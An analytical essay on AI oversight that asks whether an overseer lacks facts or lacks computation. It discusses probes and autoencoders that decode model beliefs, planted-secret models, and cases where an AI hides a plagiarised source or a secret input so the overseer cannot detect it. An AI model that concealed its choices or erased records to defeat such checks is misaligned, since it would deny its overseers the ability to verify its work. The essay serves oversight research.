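Suppose the clinic's developers train a probe to detect power failures. They can train it only on nights when they know what happened, and the failures on those nights were all long ones that left the refrigerator warm at eight. On new nights of the same kind, the probe raises an alarm for 90% of failures and for 5% of nights without one. If those rates also hold for short failures, an alarm raises the chance of a failure from 10% to 67%.

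But the probe may have learned to detect "the log will show a warm refrigerator", which the model also computes. It would then raise an alarm on 5% of nights with a short failure, the same rate as on other nights when the log reads 4°C, so an alarm would leave the chance of a failure at 10%. The two probes get the same score on the nights the developers can check, as do the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator.

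Developers can test a description of any activation by measuring how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training requires descriptions to be faithful, and found that the descriptions often include false details about the text the model was reading.

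Experiments now support the objection. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested these readers on checkable facts, such as when a book was written or whether a model had followed a misleading hint. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the model's unwritten mathematical reasoning, even though reconstruction kept improving. A developer without known answers to check against would have seen only that reconstruction was improving.

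Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the reader for claims that another model could verify against the text. This made such claims more accurate, but it doesn't directly test claims about what the model believes.

### Transfer, agreement and planted secrets

Mallen and colleagues' 75% supports decoding. It is evidence that probes can transfer from easy questions to hard ones, because the test questions were harder than any the probes had trained on. But the researchers had to know the answers to those questions to calculate the figure. Questions that no person can answer may differ from easy ones in more than difficulty, so the result may not extend to them.

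Agreement between methods helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between two detectors that used different measures of unusualness, so agreement between those two should count as little more evidence than the result of one detector.

Repeated answers from a single reader can still be useful. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, though only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. The researchers could measure accuracy because they knew the secret words. When a real model's beliefs are unknown, ten matching answers might all repeat the same error.

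Nobody can observe whether Claude suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the tool's descriptions changed as expected when they tried to change that suspicion. They made tests more realistic, which should reduce suspicion, and altered the activations directly to increase or reduce it. The descriptions generally mentioned suspicion more or less often as expected. This supports comparisons between situations better than it supports any particular rate. In one test, the tool found suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 places in each long response.

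Tests with planted secrets come closest to the real problem, because researchers know the right answer and the model doesn't volunteer it. They also rule out some false successes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier findings that a program could pass existing tests by reading the conversation alone, and that readers often reported their own knowledge instead of the other model's. Neither method can distinguish models that receive the same text and differ only in their secrets. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three Taboo models received identical text and the reader gave three different answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared Taboo models with the originals they were made from and recovered the secret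 word for most of them.

However, planted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* reports that narrow training had biased some models' activations towards their secrets, which made the internal methods "unrealistically effective". The Taboo models in Karvonen and colleagues' tests were therefore trained mostly on ordinary conversation, but each still had one simple secret. A model that knew about a power failure would have learned of it along with many other facts while doing its job.

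A decoder's descriptions are easier to trust when they point to something people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They searched the data and found questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language. If a decoder indicated that the power had failed at midnight, the clinic could ask the electricity company for its records. Without such records, the clinic would have to rely on a decoder that nobody has tested on failures of that kind.

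## Whether the line between missing knowledge and missing computation is sharp

As a matter of definition, the line between missing knowledge and missing computation seems sharp. With only the morning log, the pharmacist is wrong on 10% of nights however fast her computer is, but anyone who has the digits of 8,633 can find its factors with enough computation.

The definition relies on an imaginary overseer with unlimited time. Evidence that settles a question can be as useless as no evidence to a real overseer who lacks the time to work through it.

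### Encrypted records

Suppose the clinic's AI encrypts its record of the night, which is either "failed" or "held", and gives the result to the pharmacist. It uses the electricity company's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, but only the company has the secret key needed to decrypt it. The AI also mixes random digits into the message, because otherwise the pharmacist could encrypt both words herself and see which result matched.

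The published key and the encrypted message determine the word, since an unlimited search would find the only word that could have produced that message. By definition, the pharmacist is missing computation. But if the encryption is secure, no feasible method does noticeably better than answering "held" every night, so she is still wrong 10% of the time.

Now suppose the AI writes 0 for "held" and 1 for "failed", secretly tosses a coin, and swaps the digit if the coin lands heads. The pharmacist receives a 0 or a 1, and either one fits both words equally well. No search will ever help her, so this time she is missing information. (Cryptographers call this a one-time pad.)

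The two messages are equally unreadable, but the AI can later prove what it encrypted only if it used public-key encryption. It can reveal the word and the random digits, and the pharmacist can encrypt that word with those digits. If the result matches the message, she can be sure what the AI encrypted, though not that the record was accurate. If the AI used the coin, it can claim whichever side gives the word it prefers. An untrusted party can therefore make up for the missing computation but not for the missing information.

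### Loan pools with hidden bad loans

Encrypted text is unreadable by design. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora, Barak and colleagues found a similar effect in products that banks build from mortgages.

In the simplest model, a seller has loans of many types. Loans of the good types default half the time, and loans of the bad types, called lemons, always default. The seller knows which types are lemons, while buyers know only how common lemons are likely to be. The seller pools the loans into products, and everyone can see which loans are in which product. Each product pays a fixed sum, or nothing if too many of its loans default.

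In an illustrative example, 5% of types are lemons, each product contains 1,600 loans of different types, and a product pays nothing if more than 900 of them default. If the seller shuffles the loans honestly, a product has about 80 lemons and about 840 defaults, and it fails about 0.1% of the time. If the seller puts 200 lemons into a product, the average rises to 900 defaults and the product fails about half the time. The seller does this to a small share of the products, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. The other products contain slightly fewer lemons than buyers expect.

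A buyer with unlimited time could detect the trap without knowing which types are lemons. She would check every possible set of types to see whether any turns up too often in some group of products. A random shuffle almost never produces such a cluster, so finding one would expose the seller's tampering. With a million types and 50,000 lemons, however, the number of sets to check has more than 86,000 digits.

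Cleverer methods might avoid this search, so the result depends on an assumption. The products can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each product and each type of loan, and a line between a product and every type it contains. A booby trap is then an unusually dense patch of lines. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain ranges of sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one with a planted dense patch. Nobody has proved this. They chose the assumption to fit the best algorithms known at the time, and note that better algorithms would reduce the damage a seller can do.

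The lemon cost measures the damage as how much less the products are worth with 2n lemon types than with none. N is the number of types, M is the number of products, and D is the number of loans in each product. Constant and logarithmic factors are left out.

| What the seller offers | Lemon cost, honest pools | Lemon cost, booby trap |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without pooling | n | – |
| Products with a fixed payout | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
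| Fixed-payout products built from other such products | close to 0 | N/4 |

With a million types, 100,000 products and 1,600 loans in each product, honest pooling reduces the lemon cost to about n/4, while a booby trap raises it to about 3n. Pooling, which economists had argued protects buyers from a seller's private knowledge, here protects only buyers who can do the infeasible search.

Buyers in this market lack information about which loans are bad, and no amount of calculation would supply it. The public list of loans contains enough information to determine almost with certainty whether the seller rigged the pools, but buyers lack the computation to do so. Disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden facts, but it doesn't help buyers detect rigging because the seller has already disclosed the list.

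An honest seller can't easily prove its honesty either, because computer scientists doubt that there is always a short proof that no dense patch exists. Arora and colleagues show that sellers could design products to resist this tampering, at least in the simple model. Buyers get more evidence once loans default, but in some versions of the model they still couldn't prove that anyone had cheated.

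### Knowledge as what a reader could not have computed

Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge that accounted for limited computing power. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, contrasted their approach with earlier theories, which assumed everyone had infinite computing power and studied private events, such as a coin toss that only some people saw. They instead studied cases where everyone can see the object but has limited computing power.

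A message conveys knowledge, on their definition, only if it contains the result of a computation the receiver couldn't have done. The factors of a huge number would qualify. A list of a hundred random digits contains information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have produced a similar list by tossing coins.

They illustrate the measure with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can make up a conversation at home that no feasible test could distinguish from the real one, the call conveys zero knowledge. If the reporter produces a realistic conversation only a quarter of the time, the call conveys at most two bits, because 1/4 = 2⁻².

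Under this definition, the AI's nightly reports on the refrigerator convey no knowledge, even if they are true and the pharmacist badly needs them. She could imitate them by writing "failed" on a random 10% of nights, and the two sets of reports would look alike to anyone who didn't know what had happened. The definition works well for missing computation, but it leaves out private observations.

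The journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) treats limits on samples and limits on time separately. A judge receives samples from one of two sources and must decide which source they came from. The sources are equal if the judge can't tell them apart even with unlimited samples and time. They are statistically indistinguishable if the judge fails with unlimited time but a limited number of samples, and computationally indistinguishable if the judge fails when both are limited. The log's reading is equal on nights with and without a short power failure. The honest and rigged loan pools are only computationally indistinguishable.

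### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a reader. Their first example is intercepted messages in code. In Claude Shannon's information theory, such messages can reveal a great deal about an opponent's plans, because a reader with infinite computing power could decrypt them.

Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method f takes the evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

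H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information in X is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this is the same as Shannon's measure. For the refrigerator, the best forecast without evidence is a 10% chance of a failure, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If the AI's record is accurate, the different kinds of evidence are worth:

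| What the pharmacist holds | Usable information, unlimited reader | Usable information, feasible reader |
|---|---|---|
| Morning log reading 4°C | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Record masked by a secret coin toss | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Record in public-key encryption | 0.47 bits | about 0 bits |
| Plain record | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

Processing can create usable information. Decrypting the third record turns it into the fourth, which raises the information a feasible reader can use from almost nothing to 0.47 bits. Shannon information cannot increase this way, because a theorem called the data processing inequality states that no calculation on X can increase what X reveals about Y. Xu and colleagues point out that machine learning depends on this sort of gain in usable information, for example when a network turns an image's pixels into features that make its label easier to predict.

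### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide what a bounded reader finds in data into structure and apparent randomness. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the program's length in bits. For the best program, this length is called the epiplexity of the data, and it measures the structure that the reader can learn. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random.

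A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible test can distinguish from real coin tosses. Suppose it stretches 128 bits into a million. The sequence contains only 128 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time reader, such a sequence has nearly the maximum entropy, here almost a million bits, and hardly any structure to learn.

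They also trained language models to predict cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned Rule 15 quickly, kept improving slowly on Rule 54, and made no progress on Rule 30. The starting row determines the answer under all three rules, so the models had all the information they needed even for Rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them.

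Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues combines both shortages. They ran Rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the model. However long the model trained, its uncertainty about the result never fell below about h bits, the amount the hidden cells contributed. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, apparently because the model had to consider all 2ʰ possible settings of those cells. The h bits are due to missing information, and any uncertainty above them is due to missing computation. The researchers could separate the two because they knew how many cells they had hidden.

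A small fact can sometimes replace a great deal of computation. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to a program that simulates market crises. A risk model that is given only the simulated prices has to work out the patterns from them, but giving it the program's source code can leave almost no structure to learn.

### Overseers who are smarter than the AI

Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem in 2016, with plagiarism as an example. Suppose an AI writes a story by lightly rewording an obscure novel. The AI knows that it copied, but a reader would have to compare the story with every book in existence to find out. Christiano also modelled computations as queries to an oracle, so that the result of a calculation works like an observation. The AI has the answers to some queries that the overseer hasn't made.

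jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, stresses that greater intelligence may not help the overseer. Suppose an AI solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer can solve Sudokus too, but its own solutions mostly won't match the AI's part, so it can't easily tell whether that part belongs to a full solution. This example has an easy fix, since the AI can supply the rest.

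Another of jessicat's examples has no such fix. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 binary digits. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the input from the output. The overseer wants a string that the AI did *not* make by putting 111 in front of some short x and applying the function. If x has 100 binary digits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities. A computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, whereas the AI could make a forbidden string by applying the function once.

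An unlimited search over every x would show whether the string is truly random, because a truly random string has a negligible chance of matching any x. So the overseer is missing computation. But it is also missing a record of one choice the AI made, the 100-digit x. If a trusted log shows the x that the AI used, the overseer can check it in an instant.

One proposed solution is to let the overseer see the AI's thought process as well as its output. As jessicat points out, the overseer would then have to understand how the AI thinks, which is the same difficulty developers have in decoding activations.

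### Logical omniscience and the scandal of deduction

A common philosophical theory of knowledge has a similar difficulty. In this theory, people know whatever is true in every possible world that fits what they know. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so everyone would know all of mathematics. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience, and Halpern and Pucella compare four ways around it in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The definition of missing information uses the same kind of worlds, so it too assumes an ideal reasoner.

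One of the four ways is to add *impossible* worlds, such as one in which 8,633 is prime. Someone who hasn't done the divisions can't rule out that world. If W may include it, the number alone no longer determines whether it is prime, so what was only missing computation becomes missing information. The line would then move with every division the person did. Anyone who wants a fixed line therefore has to choose to exclude impossible worlds, which is reasonable.

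Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a blurred boundary between what people know and what they could work out. Most readers have probably learned that 91 isn't prime, but may need a moment to recall it. They can see immediately that 83,190 isn't prime, though they have probably never thought about that number. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but can't name the prime factors of 1,591 when asked, even though the two questions have the same content. A certificate uses this by replacing a question the overseer can't answer with one it can.

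A related puzzle is how much information a deduction adds. The information in a statement S is often measured as −log₂ P(S), so more surprising statements contain more information. A logical truth has probability 1, so it contains zero bits. By this measure, a conclusion adds no information to the premises it follows from, which would make mathematics uninformative. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". His solution was to distinguish depth information, which deduction can't increase, from surface information, which it can.

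Hintikka still regarded propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", as uninformative, because a mechanical procedure can answer any question in it. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, object that this procedure is probably infeasible in general. A truth table for 100 basic statements, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

D'Agostino and Floridi grade deductions by how much a reasoner has to suppose along the way. For example, a reader might learn from a report that either the power failed or the thermostat broke, and that either fault would have warmed the vaccines. To conclude that the vaccines got warm, the reader supposes first one fault and then the other, although the report doesn't establish either. D'Agostino and Floridi call these temporary suppositions virtual information. Limiting how deeply suppositions can nest inside one another gives a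 weaker logic that a computer can decide in polynomial time. Raising the limit allows more conclusions but requires more computation, and the resulting series of logics approaches full propositional logic.

On this account, the conclusions a reader can reach depend on how much reasoning the reader can do. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) calls deduction an "informative, albeit non-empirical, activity". That seems right for an overseer, who may learn a lot from a proof without any new observations.

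### Knowledge absorbed from data

A language model learns from more text than anyone could read. Reading ten trillion words at 250 words per minute without a break would take about 76,000 years. Suppose the model has learned from millions of clinic records that a certain vaccine spoils faster after it has been frozen.

Whether a model's overseer lacks facts or time depends on whether the relevant records are available. If they are in a public archive, the overseer counts as having them and lacks only the time to analyse them. If the developer keeps them private or has deleted them, the overseer lacks facts. The model's knowledge is the same either way. A decision about access to data can therefore change the judgement about what the overseer is missing.

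Some knowledge can be learned without any records. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Everything it learned follows from the rules, which anyone can look up. A chess player who wants to know why AlphaZero prefers a move is therefore missing only computation, although the answer may seem to come from long experience.

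Friedl and colleagues give a pair of examples that separate new observations from better use of old ones. Astronomers had worked out that Neptune existed, and roughly where it was, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by about one degree. In Friedl and colleagues' diagrams, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision.

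In their other example, a drone sends every measurement from its camera and its LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses, to both its AI and a human. The AI uses the LiDAR points to judge the shapes and distances of objects, but the human can't interpret them.

The human seems to be missing computation, and might need only a program that draws the points as a picture. But if nobody has told the human how the sensor encodes distance, they are also missing a fact, which a manual could supply. Without it, the same numbers could come from a near object under one encoding or a distant one under another. Such background knowledge is easy to overlook when listing what an overseer has.

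### A summary that people can judge

Imitative generalisation tries to give people the benefit of data they could never read. In an early version of the idea, Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, considers a large set of past cases x with known answers y, and a set of new cases without answers. A computer searches for a summary z of the past cases that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

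where both probabilities are human judgements. The first is how plausible people find the summary before seeing the data, and the second is how well they predict the known answers when they use it. People then apply the best summary to the new cases. Neural networks imitate the human judgements to save time, but they train on a random sample of the same cases they will have to judge.

Suppose every vial in the clinic's records that stayed warm for six hours spoiled, and all of these vials were in blue boxes. "Warm vials spoil" and "vials in blue boxes spoil" fit the records equally well, so a network trained directly on the records could learn either rule. If people find the first a thousand times more plausible, the search will select that rule, which will still work at a clinic that uses white boxes.

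The method makes up for a lack of time if the search can use the records. If the developer has the only copy, an outside overseer can judge whether the summary is plausible but not whether it fits the data.

The summary may also be too large to read. In a later comment, Christiano expected that a summary good enough to compete with an ordinary neural network would have to look much like the network's weights. At one number per second, 100 billion weights would take over 3,000 years to read, so people would need debate or AI assistants to use the summary. *notes on learning the prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

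### Three ways to draw the line

People classifying these cases could define the line by what the overseer has, measure both shortages on a single scale of the resources needed to overcome them, or sort cases by what would fix them.

| Case | Would unlimited computation settle it? | What would settle it more cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure, morning log only | No | A trusted reading from 3 a.m. |
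| Record in public-key encryption | Yes | The AI's word and random digits |
| Possibly rigged loan pools | Almost certainly | Trusted records of how the seller made them |
| String that may come from SHA-256 | Almost certainly | A trusted log of the AI's calculations |
| LiDAR feed with a known encoding | As far as the measurements allow | Software that draws the points |
| Pattern in public training data | Yes, if the data settle it | A summary that people can check |
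| Pattern in deleted training data | No | New records or an experiment |

The definition makes the line sharp once somebody has stated the exact question and listed everything the overseer has. It explains why the encrypted record and the coin-masked record are different, although both are unreadable. It also explains why a new algorithm could one day expose every rigged loan pool but could never recover last night's power failure from the morning log. But the distinction may be little comfort to the buyer of a rigged product, who loses the same money whether the proof of fraud is too hard to compute or doesn't exist.

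A single scale lets us compare missing knowledge with missing computation and trade one for the other. Information-based complexity, the theory behind the radius of information, already adds the effort of taking readings to the effort of calculating. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) praises usable information for putting many comparisons on "a common scale". This view explains why a simulator's source code can replace months of studying its output, or a 100-digit log entry 40,000 years of search.

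But the scale counts 0.47 bits from a decrypted message the same as 0.47 bits from a new sensor, even though they differ for an overseer who doesn't trust the AI. The AI can prove which word it encrypted, but if it reports a sensor reading, the pharmacist has to trust either the AI or the sensor. Measuring usable information also requires cases with known answers, and an overseer who never finds out whether the power failed has none. In the case of the morning log, no amount of calculation alone would give an answer.

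Sorting by remedy means classifying a gap by whether the overseer should spend its money on time and assistants or on sensors and records. This is the most practical of the three approaches for somebody with a budget, and it handles the SHA-256 string better than the definition does. By definition the overseer needs computation, but keeping a log makes more sense than paying for 40,000 years of computation. However, the cheapest remedy changes with technology and access, and an overseer may hire ten more reviewers before discovering that it needed a sensor, a mistake the definition can rule out in advance.

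An overseer can use both the definition and the remedies because they serve different purposes. The definition lets the overseer tell whether an argument from an untrusted AI could settle the matter. Even when such an argument exists, it may be long or hard to find, as with the loan pools.

Suppose the AI made its string from a 100-digit x and then erased every trace of x. The string still determines the answer, so by definition the overseer is still missing only computation, but the overseer has lost its only feasible way to find the answer.
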